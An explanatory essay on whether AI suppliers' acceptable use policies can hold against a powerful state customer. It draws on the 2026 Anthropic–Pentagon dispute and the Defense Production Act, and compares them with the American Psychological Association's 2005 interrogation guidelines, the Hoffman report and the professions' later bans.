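# Can acceptable use policies hold when a powerful state is the customer?

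## What a usage restriction is, and why a state is not an ordinary customer

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) models attach an acceptable use policy, a list of uses that the customer agrees to avoid. When the customer is a government, the policy may forbid something that the government wants to do and considers legal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced this conflict in 2026. It had supplied the US military on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human involvement. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, the department designated it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that excludes a supplier on national security grounds. A federal appeals court upheld that decision by two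 votes to one on September 25, 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The government has a serious case. It answers for military operations, and it cannot easily plan them around software that may refuse. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took up the department's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. The government can also object that an unelected private contractor would be deciding which lawful acts the armed forces may carry out. The supplier's case starts from the fact that Congress has set no substantive rules for military AI. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the dispute to that gap. Without such rules, "lawful" includes uses that nobody has debated, and the company that built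 the model may know better than the buyer how badly it would perform them.

### How a restriction binds

An acceptable use policy is contractual, so it binds only the parties who agreed to it. A supplier who finds a breach can terminate or seek whatever remedy the agreement provides. Such policies are ordinary in government purchasing. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, by the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman, explains that when an agency buys a commercial product on commercial terms, the seller's standard conditions are the starting point. The agency can ask for broader rights, but the seller must agree and often wants more money for them. The Center for American Progress noted that the two limits in the Anthropic dispute were a small part of a much longer policy, and Anthropic was reportedly willing to loosen the rest.

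A professional prohibition is a rule by which a professional association forbids its members to take part in something, such as an interrogation or an execution. The association can censure or expel members who break it. Expulsion alone does not end a career, because in the United States the right to practise comes from a state licensing board, so the rule can end a career only where a board will act on it. But the prohibition applies to members in any job, and employers such as military hospitals and prisons don't have to agree to it.

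An "any lawful use" clause is a contract term that lets the government use a product for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's own policy prohibits it. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Department of War, ordered the department to add such language to its AI contracts within 180 days. In the same memo, he told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, interprets that wording as aimed at technical safeguards as well as contract terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has since drafted a clause that would bar AI systems from refusing requests based on a supplier's discretionary policies.

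Contracts of this kind can still mention surveillance or weapons, usually by citing the statutes and directives that already govern them. Citing these limits has some value because a supplier generally cannot sue over someone else's constitutional rights, but it can treat a violation as a breach of contract if the contract repeats the constitutional limit. The supplier still gets no say over uses that the government believes to be legal.

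### What a state can do that other buyers cannot

A private customer who dislikes a restriction can bargain, sue or buy elsewhere. A government can do the same, and it also has powers that come from being a government.

Some of them are built into federal contracting. The government can end a contract for its own convenience, without any fault on the supplier's side, and it can direct changes to the work. If the two sides disagree, Tillipman explains, the contractor typically has to keep performing and pursue relief afterwards, usually in money. A supplier who believes that an agency has crossed a line may therefore have to go on serving it for months while the claim proceeds. (Many of the military's AI deals are looser agreements outside the standard rulebook, where these rights depend on what the parties negotiated.)

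The state can also hide how it uses the product. On a classified network, the supplier's staff need clearances to learn what the product is doing, and those who learn it may commit a crime by telling anyone. An ordinary firm can ask for confidentiality but cannot imprison people for breaking it.

A state can also change the law that a restriction depends on. A restriction that forbids only unlawful uses covers less each time the legislature legalises one of them, and some of the rules that AI contracts cite are not even statutes. The military's main rule on autonomous weapons is a departmental directive, which the department can rewrite. OpenAI says its agreement with the department fixes the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing. A true freeze would be a real restriction, but Washington Technology found only limited support for one in the published excerpts. Officials can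 also reinterpret a law without changing it, and theirs is often the only interpretation available at the moment of use.

A state that excludes a supplier can cost it more than a single sale. After the dispute with Anthropic, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic has put the damage from the supply chain risk designation at billions of dollars in lost business. The state's remaining power, forcing an unwilling supplier to sell, could be used to override a refusal and is the most drastic.

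### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to turn civilian industry towards military needs. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four of the Act's original seven sets of powers expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three that remain. Title I lets the President demand priority for government contracts and require companies to accept them, Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII contains definitions and various general powers. Presidents of both parties have stretched the Act well beyond war. Trump and Joe Biden both used it for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Biden also used it for baby formula and clean energy. Grabow (2026),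 in *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention.

Title I is the part that matters to a supplier who refuses, and it gives the government three powers. First, the government can require a company to fill its order before everyone else's. For an AI company this would mean serving the military first, with the same product that other customers get. Agencies routinely use this power, including for software. Second, the President can require any company he finds capable to accept and perform a contract. Third, under the allocation power, he can direct who gets materials, services and facilities, "upon such conditions" as he judges national defence to need. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way in the Korean War, but Rozenshtein, drawing on work by the former military appeals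 judge James Baker, reports that it has barely used the allocation power since.

These powers have limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the need cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A company that defies a valid order faces criminal penalties.

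In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, and lawyers disagreed about whether Title I would let the government obtain a model without its restrictions. The answer depends largely on which restrictions he meant. If the government asked for the existing Claude without the contractual limits on use, it could argue that the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and abilities are the same and only the conditions of sale differ. The text of the allocation power explicitly mentions "conditions". Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service, that it sells Claude to nobody without them, and that the government is therefore ordering a new product. Agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security have held that the Act covers products a company does not normally make. Baker answers that Congress would have had to write so large a power into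 the text, and it did not. The Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, under which judges distrust claims of vast authority based on vague wording, helps the company. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side was sure to win, and Rozenshtein gives the government a slight edge because the allocation language is so broad.

A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its learned refusals would have a weaker legal basis, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could argue that the Defense Production Act's definition of "services" covers developing critical technology. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. But the FBI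 relied on a more general statute, while the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion. Forced retraining would also raise a free speech question that courts have not settled, since a company might claim that its choices in training a model are editorial.

According to Courthouse News, a specialist on the Act said that no government had ever used it to force out a product its maker thought unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. The contractual limits seem vulnerable to the Act, and the trained refusals somewhat less so, but with little precedent, both judgements rest on interpreting a text written with factories in mind.

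The Act needs regular renewal. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that it has always had an expiry date. It lapsed briefly in late 2025 before Congress extended it to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains a further extension, to December 11, drafted for the stopgap funding bill that became law in early September. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a longer renewal that would confine Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. That limit might restrain a president less than it seems to, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

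### When a refusal is believable

Economists and political scientists use the term "credible commitment" for a promise that others have reason to believe. A promise to refuse is easy to publish but harder to keep once a state demands what the policy forbids. An official who reads the policy will therefore want to know whether the company will still be able to refuse at that point, and whether it could withstand the consequences. If either answer is no, the official can treat the restriction as an opening position in a negotiation.

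The state's powers affect both how much a company loses by refusing and whether it is able to refuse. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Defense Department had a ceiling of $200 million. By its own estimate, refusing would cost Anthropic at least ten times that amount. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude running if Anthropic had told the military to stop. A right to terminate the agreement is worth little if the state can keep using the product anyway.

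A state's legal powers can also have an effect without being used. Baker observed that the mere availability of a legal authority may be enough to get a result through consultation. Uncertainty about the Defense Production Act can therefore favour the government, because the company would have to weigh a lawsuit it might lose against possible prosecution. Rozenshtein expected a company under a formal order to comply under protest and go straight to court. Other suppliers are also watching. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in asking the appeals court to reconsider, argued that the ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing the department's demands.

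Governments also have trouble committing to their promises. The Defense Department accepted Anthropic's limits, but within months its leadership wanted them removed. A supplier that gives up some protections in return for an official promise has to consider whether a later memo will reverse it.

### Three senses in which a restriction can hold

People who ask whether a restriction held may mean any of three things. Suppose a medical association forbids doctors to take part in executions. The rule holds on paper if the association keeps it in its code and doesn't define "take part" so narrowly that nothing counts. It is obeyed if doctors stay away from executions. It changes the state's conduct if the state carries out fewer executions or changes how it does them.

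A restriction can achieve one of these outcomes without the others. A rule may stand in the code for decades while some members quietly ignore it. Or every member may obey, and the prison may train a technician instead. This is substitution, in which the state turns to another supplier or profession when one refuses. When the demand came, Anthropic kept its two limits and accepted the consequences, so its restriction held on paper and was obeyed. Within hours OpenAI had a deal with the same department. It is much harder to establish whether any surveillance or weapons programme went differently as a result, because that requires knowing what officials would otherwise have done, often in secret.

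Following a rule may be worth something even if the state's conduct stays the same. A doctor who refuses to do what the rule forbids has at least not done it, and may regard that as the rule's whole purpose. A company could say the same about its usage policy. But if it advertises the policy as protection for the public, it has made a claim about what the state will do.

### What the professions can and cannot teach

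AI companies have sold to armed forces for only a few years. Psychologists and doctors have dealt for much longer with governments that want their skills for purposes their colleagues condemn, and they have left a record of who wrote the rules, who read them narrowly and who was punished. Officials in those cases made much the same argument, that the work was lawful and that it was up to the government to interpret the law.

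The comparison is weak in several ways. A professional prohibition applies to individuals, who may hold a licence that someone else can take away. No outside board licenses an AI company to sell models, and a company that waives its usage policy for a large customer breaks only its own rule. Medicine also has a long tradition of refusing certain work. Its members absorb that tradition in training, and a new employer cannot easily bargain over it. Usage policies are only a few years old, and the companies that write them can revise them quickly.

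The largest difference is that a psychologist who walks out of an interrogation room takes the skill along, while a model can keep working after its maker objects if the customer possesses it or has the power to keep the service running. But a company that hosts the model on its own computers can block a use for every user at once, which no professional association can do. That makes the company's restriction easier to enforce, and it also gives a military customer a reason not to tolerate one.

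## How the psychologists' interrogation rules were written, 2002 to 2008

The American Psychological Association is the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, with more than 120,000 members. In 2005 it adopted guidelines for members who work on national security interrogations. These forbade taking part in torture but let psychologists keep advising interrogators at Guantánamo Bay and other military prisons. A decade later the association hired outside lawyers to investigate how this had happened. Their report, *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015), usually called the Hoffman report, concluded that association officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the guidelines loose. Several psychologists criticised in the report say its findings are wrong,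 and their defamation suit is still in the courts.

David Hoffman, of the firm Sidley Austin, led a team of six attorneys. Over nearly eight months, they reviewed more than 50,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews with 148 people, including the association's leading critics, many of its past and present officials, and former CIA and military staff. The association gave the team access to its files, and its staff had kept a lot of old email, especially from 2004 onwards. But the team had no subpoena power or security clearances, a few important witnesses refused to talk, and some requests for government records were still pending when the lawyers finished. The evidence is therefore much better on what the association's staff did than on what the military intended.

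### What the government counted as torture

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the CIA to use "enhanced interrogation techniques", which included waterboarding, stress positions and sleep deprivation. The Secretary of Defense approved a similar set for the military, without waterboarding. In 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets federal law for the executive branch, gave the CIA a narrow definition of torture. Physical pain counted as torture only if it matched the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure, and psychological harm counted only if it lasted for months or years. An interrogator who did not intend to cause severe mental pain had not committed torture, and consulting experts beforehand was one way to show that he lacked that intent.

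Much of this was public by June 2005, along with detailed allegations of abuse at Guantánamo and at secret CIA prisons. If a profession banned "torture" without defining it, the ban would cover only what the government, by its own interpretation, already prohibited. According to Hoffman and colleagues, the association's officials knew this when they wrote their guidelines.

### The 2002 change to Standard 1.02

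By then the association had loosened its Ethics Code in another way. In 2002 it expanded Standard 1.02, which deals with conflicts between the code and the law. A psychologist had to try to resolve such a conflict first, but if that failed, she could follow the "law, regulations, or other governing legal authority", which included military orders, without violating the code. Critics later called this a "Nuremberg defense", after the plea of Nazi defendants that they had only obeyed orders.

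Hoffman and colleagues found that the drafters had made the meaningful changes before September 11, 2001, and had not been trying to help interrogators, although the date of the change could suggest that they were. In the 1990s the association's leaders had decided that their ethics programme was too hard on psychologists. They wanted more teaching and less punishment, and they worried about lawsuits from members whom the association had disciplined. Someone did raise the Nuremberg problem with officials during the revision, but the officials failed to follow it up.

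The revision also left the code inconsistent. Its nonbinding introduction allowed members to follow the law in a manner "consistent with basic principles of human rights", but the binding standard lacked those words. In August 2005 the association's policymaking assembly, the Council of Representatives, told the Ethics Committee to consider adding them. Stephen Behnke, the association's ethics director, drafted the committee's refusal a month later. He then spent about four years obstructing the amendment, sometimes with help from Army psychologists. It passed in 2010, after the council set a deadline.

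A change that the drafters made for other reasons later became useful to the military. After the government's lawyers redefined torture, a psychologist could obey an order that the code prohibited, and the government itself had decided whether the order was legal.

### Choosing the task force

The abuses at Abu Ghraib, the US military prison in Iraq, became public in April 2004, and members began asking the association to respond. In November the *New York Times* described a leaked Red Cross report, which alleged that psychologists at Guantánamo had taken part in coercion "tantamount to torture". Within days Gerald Koocher, the association's president-elect, suggested a task force, which became the Presidential Task Force on Psychological Ethics and National Security (PENS). The investigators believe he suggested it partly to prevent a harsher resolution in the council.

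Staff first proposed ten members, only four of whom worked for the military. The balance changed after two Army psychologists, Morgan Banks and Debra Dunivin, became involved. Banks was the senior psychologist at Army Special Operations Command, and Dunivin was the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantánamo. Banks commented confidentially on the wording of the proposal before the association's board voted on it in February 2005. Dunivin told Behnke and the association's president, Ron Levant, that Banks had to be a member. In March, the day before the selection committee met, she sent Behnke a letter naming five of the six Defense Department psychologists the committee went on to choose. The committee had that letter and one other document, a binder of 111 nominees, about 70 per cent of whom worked outside the military and the government.

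The committee picked ten people. Six worked for the Defense Department, one of them as a contractor, and some also had CIA or other intelligence experience. The chair, who came from the association's Ethics Committee, had no vote, so the Defense Department members had a six-to-three majority. Koocher attended as a liaison from the board and argued aggressively against the three voting members from outside the department.

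Russ Newman, who ran the association's powerful Practice Directorate, also had a clear conflict of interest, because he was married to Dunivin and the guidelines would directly affect her work. When the task force invited suggestions for observers, a board member proposed Newman within twenty minutes, and Banks seconded him ten minutes later. Newman then spoke forcefully at the meeting. At least six senior officials knew about the marriage and about some or all of the couple's involvement, but none of them disclosed the conflict or kept Newman out. Jean Maria Arrigo, one of the three outsiders, suggested inviting the American Medical Association's ethicist and got no response.

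### "Safe, legal, ethical, and effective"

The members began corresponding on an email list in April 2005. Behnke wrote almost all of the chair's messages, which she posted word for word, as both admitted to the investigators. On the list, Banks proposed that interrogation methods should be "safe, legal, ethical, and effective". He and Dunivin had already used the phrase as the framework of a draft Defense Department policy. Behnke then recommended the phrase to the members in a message under the chair's name.

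The protection the phrase offers depends on how somebody interprets each of its terms. The Justice Department determined what counted as "legal." "Safe" depended on how much pain or distress a person can take without harm, and Banks told the investigators that some stress positions were safe. "Ethical" gave the members no guidance, since they were supposed to be working out what was ethical. "Effective" gave the psychologist a duty to help the interrogation succeed.

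Arrigo also asked on the list whether a professional association could enforce ethical rules in a classified setting. Koocher rebuffed her sharply. Her question was a good one, because the association would rely on the military to tell it what its members were doing.

### Three days in June

The task force met in the association's board room from June 24 to 26, 2005, and Behnke drafted its report during the discussion. Michael Wessells, a professor at Columbia University who worked mostly in war zones, tried twice to make the rules stricter.

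He first proposed defining the key terms by the Geneva Conventions, whose Common Article 3 prohibits cruel, humiliating and degrading treatment of detainees. The government maintained that the Conventions did not cover the men at Guantánamo, but Wessells argued that psychologists should bind themselves to the Conventions anyway. The Defense Department members said they agreed in principle but, as officials, could not accept limits that went beyond US law. Hoffman and colleagues allow that this position may have been understandable for the government, but a private association was free to take a different one. Koocher, who did not represent the government, called international law a "distraction", and the task force left it out except where US law had already incorporated it.

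Wessells then asked for specific limits, either a list of forbidden techniques or a statement of whether a psychologist could help inflict pain or distress on purpose. Behnke's draft had a weak version of such a statement. It barred psychologists from advising on techniques that cause psychological distress, except for a "clear, legitimate purpose" such as preventing violence. Banks and some of his colleagues objected even to that. Banks handwrote a replacement that required psychologists only to be "mindful" that the detainee might be innocent and might know nothing of interest. His wording went into the final report.

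The military members disagreed about how specific the guidelines should be. Bryce Lefever, a Navy psychologist, thought guidelines without specific lines would achieve little, although he would have drawn the lines in very different places from Wessells. He gave up when he saw that the association's leaders would not insist on any, and he told the investigators that the outcome was a failure of leadership. Scott Shumate, from a Defense Department counter-intelligence unit, gave a franker reason for leaving examples out, saying they would alarm people.

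Behnke promised the outsiders a casebook of concrete examples. Wessells remembers him saying it would take four to six months. All three outsiders accepted the report, and the association's leaders later cited their approval as evidence of consensus. The investigators thought this unfair, given the promise and the pressure the outsiders were under. Wessells resigned in January 2006, after learning that nobody had started the casebook. In 2011 Behnke produced thirty pages of examples, which he told colleagues he would post "quietly, very quietly" on the association's website.

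The report set some real limits. The task force rejected a CIA psychologist's argument that the Ethics Code should not cover national security work. It also said that a psychologist could not both treat a detainee and advise on his interrogation. The Defense Department members opposed neither point. Other passages were looser. Psychologists could read a detainee's medical records if they did not use them to his detriment. Banks had asked for this, arguing that a psychologist should know, for example, whether a prisoner about to get a candy bar as a reward was diabetic. When Behnke quoted the code's general principles, he left out the sentence in which psychologists undertake to "do no harm".

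### The safety argument

The best argument for keeping psychologists in the interrogation room was that they protected the detainee. People who hold complete power over a prisoner tend to use more and more of it, which psychologists call behavioural drift. Banks and Behnke maintained that a psychologist is trained to notice this drift and can stop the interrogator. The military already used psychologists as monitors in its SERE schools, where instructors play captors so that troops can practise resisting interrogation. If psychologists withdrew on principle, the argument went, the interrogations would continue without them and the prisoners would be worse off.

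Hoffman and colleagues thought it reasonable that psychologists would be among the best candidates for restraining interrogators. But they objected that the guidelines also gave the same psychologist the job of making the interrogation effective. A psychologist who has been helping an interrogator get information is badly placed to tell him that he has gone too far, especially without a written limit to point to. Unlike detainees, trainees in a SERE school have consented, and nobody there believes that lives depend on what they reveal. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that whether a psychologist could manage both roles depended on the person and the situation.

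If safety had been the only purpose, the task force could have limited psychologists to monitoring, or to recommending methods that build rapport with the prisoner. The guidelines contain neither limit, although some defenders of the association said it had meant only the second. Michael Gelles, a Navy criminal investigator on the task force, pointed out that a monitoring-only rule would have ended the advice psychologists normally give to law enforcement. His point is fair for criminal investigations, where courts and defence lawyers provide other protections, but Guantánamo lacked those protections.

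### Adoption within a week

The task force finished on Sunday, June 26. By Friday, July 1, the association's board had declared an emergency and adopted the 12 guidelines as official policy. Adopting policy was normally the council's job, and it was due to meet about six weeks later.

Levant, the president, told the board that the emergency was bad press. The *New York Times* had just contrasted the association's unclear position with that of the American Psychiatric Association, whose guidelines prohibited the conduct that former interrogators had described. The *New Yorker* was about to publish an article on harsh interrogations. The Defense Department was impatient too. On June 30 a staff member told colleagues that an assistant to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld would be waiting by the fax machine. One board member asked for a passage on evidence that torture does not yield good information.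 Behnke advised against it because the task force might not have been comfortable with it, and the passage was not included.

The board voted by email, without a meeting or a call. The investigators found votes from 11 of its 12 members, but the law of the District of Columbia, where the association is based, required signed votes from all 12, so the adoption may have been invalid. Nobody seems to have noticed at the time, and within days Levant told readers of the *New York Times* that the association had "strict ethical guidelines".

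### Clearing statements with the Army

Over the next three years Behnke defended the guidelines in public. When a reporter called or a board member raised a question, he regularly sent Banks a proposed answer for approval before replying. In one email he told Banks that "discretion about prior review is essential". Behnke, the association's ethics director, also helped Banks write a strong letter to its president that appeared to be an independent message from the military.

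From 2006, Behnke taught ethics, for a fee, on the Army's training course for psychologists who support interrogations. Most of the money seems to have gone to the association. His supervisor knew about the arrangement, but the board did not. In his annual reports for 2006 and 2007, Behnke listed the sessions as workshops in Sierra Vista, Arizona, and did not mention the Army base. He gave no details, as he and Dunivin had agreed.

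Council members kept proposing resolutions to take psychologists out of interrogations at Guantánamo. Behnke seldom opposed these directly. He offered to help the sponsors draft them, then softened the wording that would have hurt the Defense Department. He urged the sponsors to involve the association's division of military psychologists for the sake of consensus. He also wrote letters of opposition for prominent military psychologists to send under their own names. The council passed resolutions in 2006 and 2007 that added restrictions, but the investigators judged them much weaker than they would have been without his efforts. The association's members got a stronger measure only by bypassing the council with a petition, which passed in 2008.

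### Why the association went along

Hoffman and colleagues found that the association's main motive was to please the Defense Department. The department was one of the largest employers of psychologists and paid for a good deal of their research. It had also run a trial that trained psychologists to prescribe psychiatric drugs, which mattered to a profession that competes with psychiatry. The association also wanted to improve its press coverage and avoid restricting a growing field of work. Its officials wrote many emails about messaging and very few about what position would be ethical.

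In 2005 the department was also deciding which professions would support interrogations. In June 2006 it issued an instruction that made psychologists the usual choice and allowed psychiatrists only when no qualified psychologist was available. William Winkenwerder, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Health Affairs, said that the Psychological Association's "clear support" had influenced the decision, and that the psychiatrists had not been as supportive. This preference gave the psychologists something to lose by refusing. The Hoffman report suggests that a firm stand by all the health professions might have changed the government's position. That may be so, but this episode counts against it, because the psychiatrists' stand on its own seems mainly to have moved the work to psychologists.

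The investigators found that the association's officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided learning more. They did not find that the officials actually knew about the "enhanced" interrogation programme. The charge is serious, though less so than knowingly assisting torture, and the investigators inferred it from what the officials read in the press and what they chose not to ask.

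### How the rule avoided a breach

The Defense Department's own people supplied the framework, replaced the paragraph that might have restricted them and held the majority on the task force. A psychologist who did what the department permitted would usually also be complying with the association's guidelines, and could cite Standard 1.02 in defence if someone objected that the conduct still violated the Ethics Code. The department therefore had little need to pressure psychologists into breaking the association's rules, or to replace them with people the rules did not cover.

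The prohibition on torture thus stayed in the written rules throughout. Psychologists could mostly obey it without changing what they did, because the department's lawyers decided what it covered. Banks's draft also became the official policy of the Army's medical command in October 2006, almost unchanged, and the 2013 version still included the whole PENS report. The military could then cite an outside profession's ethical standards to support rules that its own psychologist had drafted.

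### The dispute over the Hoffman report

The association's military division has contested the findings since 2015. The Society for Military Psychology's *The Hoffman Report* collects the rebuttals. A task force of the division questioned the accuracy and completeness of the review, which had cost almost $5 million. Banks, Dunivin, Newman and Larry James, an Army psychologist who had served on the PENS task force, called the review a "rhetoric-laden prosecutorial brief". Their most specific complaint is that Hoffman left out "very restrictive" Defense Department guidelines that already governed military interrogations in 2005. Hoffman and his colleagues had written that the department's guidance was general and did not prohibit stress positions or sleep deprivation. In 2016 the association rehired Hoffman to review these objections. Former chairs of its Ethics Committee protested that reviewing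 his own work was a conflict of interest.

In 2017 the same four and Behnke sued Hoffman, his firm and the association. According to Psychotherapy Notes' *Lawsuit accuses APA of defamation over torture report*, they allege that Hoffman worked with longstanding critics of the association to produce a one-sided account, which the association then used to scapegoat them. Hoffman's team took documents from three leading critics, Steven Reisner, Stephen Soldz and Nathaniel Raymond, but rejected some of the critics' main theories. It found no evidence that the association wanted to provide the expert opinions on which the Justice Department's definition of torture relied. It also found no evidence that the CIA had influenced the guidelines, although the association had dealt closely with the agency until 2004.

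The dispute has affected scholarship too. In *Compromise on APA torture paper*, Symons describes a journal article that used the alleged collusion to teach students about obedience and groupthink. Koocher complained that the article was one-sided and did not mention the lawsuit. The editors retracted it, then republished it and told readers in a note to follow the case.

An Ohio judge ruled that he had no jurisdiction over the suit, as The Psychology Times' *Hoffman Report Defamation Suit Continues in Washington DC* (2018) reported, and the plaintiffs filed again in Washington. The trial court there dismissed the case under a local law against suits meant to silence public debate. Banks, Dunivin and James appealed, which led to a long dispute over whether that law was valid. The full D.C. Court of Appeals unanimously upheld the law in *Banks v. Hoffman* (2025) and sent the remaining issues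 back to a smaller panel. The panel reversed the dismissal on May 15, 2026, according to the timeline in Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Banks v. Hoffman* (2023), and the defendants asked the full court to rehear the case.

The May ruling depended on a March 2005 guidance document for psychologists. The panel asked whether a reasonable juror could read it as contradicting what Hoffman had written, and it sent the case back so that both sides could gather evidence. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which defends journalists and supports the defendants, objected that this was the wrong test. If the plaintiffs count as public officials, which the panel left open, they must show that Hoffman knew his statements were false or seriously doubted them, so an honest misreading of an ambiguous document would not be enough. None of the appeal rulings decides whether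 the Hoffman report is accurate.

The plaintiffs may be right about the military's rules. About a year after the PENS meeting, a psychologist at Guantánamo complained to Behnke that she and her colleagues had lost the access to medical records that the association's guidelines still allowed, so practice there had become stricter than the guidelines on at least one point. If the military's 2005 rules were as restrictive as the plaintiffs say, the association did less to enable abuse than Hoffman concluded. But any protection those rules gave detainees would have come from the Defense Department, which could withdraw it without consulting the association.

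## What restored the psychologists' prohibition, and what it changed at Guantánamo

The American Psychological Association took ten years after issuing its 2005 PENS guidelines to ban psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. Its leaders resisted for most of that time, under pressure from a small group of dissenting members, human rights organisations and reporters. Doctors and psychiatrists adopted stricter rules within a year of the PENS guidelines.

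### Doctors and psychiatrists refuse, 2006

In May 2006 the American Psychiatric Association told its members, who are medical doctors, not to take direct part in interrogating anyone in military or civilian custody. This ruled out being in the interrogation room, suggesting questions and advising on specific techniques, Psychiatric News reported in *Military Looks to Psychologists For Advice on Interrogations*. The American Medical Association reached much the same conclusion in June. Physicians for Human Rights, a campaigning group, noted that the World Medical Association had just adopted a similar policy.

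A psychiatrist who sat in on an interrogation broke the psychiatrists' rule even if the Justice Department had approved every technique, because the rule did not depend on what "torture" meant. The PENS guidelines allowed psychologists to do the advisory work that the psychiatrists had prohibited.

On June 6, weeks after the psychiatrists' decision, the Pentagon issued the instruction that made psychologists the usual choice for this work (Department of Defense, 2006). A "behavioral science consultant" could assess a detainee's personality, watch interrogations and advise the interrogators, but could not conduct interrogations or treat detainees. Appointing a physician instead required the approval of Winkenwerder, the health official who had cited the psychologists' support when explaining why the Pentagon preferred them.

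This is the clearest case of substitution among the professions. The psychiatrists' rule formally remained in place, but interrogators got their advice from psychologists, whose rule was looser. Psychiatrists had done this work before, and ProPublica mentions one who served on the consultation team at Guantánamo in 2002. Still, their new rule may not have been decisive. The Pentagon also argued that psychologists traditionally did this kind of work, and its staff had probably drafted much of the instruction before the psychiatrists voted. The Pentagon did not accept that the prohibition bound it, and the exception for physicians allowed it to assign a psychiatrist to the work the profession had just forbidden.

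### The members' referendum, 2008

The dissenting psychologists first turned to the association's Council of Representatives, which in August 2007 rejected a ban on taking part in interrogations at Guantánamo and similar prisons. Democracy Now! reported that the council instead prohibited involvement in interrogations that used any of at least 14 listed methods, including sleep deprivation and mock executions. The council also turned down an amendment that would have limited psychologists at such sites to treating people, according to the American Psychiatric Association. Members now had a list of forbidden techniques, which Michael Wessells had asked for in vain on the PENS task force, but they could still advise interrogators who used other methods.

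The dissidents then found a way around the council. Scoop's *Psychologists Reject the Dark Side* reports that members withholding their dues in protest discovered a by-law, never used before, that let members force a referendum. Dan Aalbers, Brad Olson and Ruth Fallenbaum wrote the referendum text, and supporters collected more than 1,000 signatures. Soldz's *Vote Against Torture Collusion* reports that Jean Maria Arrigo, who had served on the PENS task force and then publicly attacked its report, announced that she had voted yes.

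The measure barred psychologists from working wherever people were held outside, or in violation of, international law or the US Constitution. Human Rights First's *Psychologists Take a Firm Stand Against Torture* gives the one exception, for psychologists "working directly for the persons being detained" or for an independent third party protecting human rights. The measure therefore covered much more than interrogation, since a military psychologist who treated detainees worked for neither the detainees nor such a third party. In their official ballot statement, reproduced by the blogger Valtin (2008), opponents called the measure overbroad and warned that it would harm vulnerable people and put ethical psychologists at risk.

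The members approved the referendum by 8,792 votes to 6,157, or 58.8 per cent, according to JURIST's *US psychologist group bars participation in military interrogations* (2008). The Coalition for Ethical Psychology's *Coalition Statement on APA Referendum* (2008) called the turnout the highest in the association's history.

At first the vote changed little. Association officials suggested that they might take up to a year to implement it, but on October 2 the association's president, Alan Kazdin, surprised the campaigners by writing to President Bush. Democracy Now! (2008) quoted the letter, in which Kazdin told Bush that the new policy prohibited any involvement in interrogations at unlawful detention sites. S. Ward Casscells, Winkenwerder's successor, replied in December in a letter that the Department of Defense (2010) later released. He wrote that the department's policy was to use psychologists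 as consultants to interrogations, and that the need for such consultations was continuing. He offered further dialogue about "our common policies of lawful and humane treatment of detainees".

Casscells could write as if there were no conflict because the referendum applied only to unlawful sites and didn't say who would decide which sites were unlawful. The administration considered Guantánamo lawful. The members had also changed the association's policy without changing its Ethics Code, which is what the association enforces. A psychologist could also avoid the association's discipline by resigning. After the vote, the ACLU quoted a commentator who pointed out that one Army psychologist on the interrogation teams had already resigned her membership.

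### The code and the ban, 2010 to 2015

In February 2010 the association amended Standard 1.02, which had let psychologists follow the law or military orders when these conflicted with the Ethics Code. Physicians for Human Rights (2010) had been campaigning for the change since 2006, along with the Coalition for an Ethical Psychology. According to BioEdge's *No more violations of human rights, say US psychologists*, the amended standard took effect that June and could never be used to "justify or defend violating human rights".

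Unlike the referendum, this changed the enforceable code. It took away a defence an accused psychologist might have raised, but it did not require anyone to leave Guantánamo. To enforce it, somebody would have to bring a complaint and show that the psychologist's actions had violated human rights, and most of the evidence was classified.

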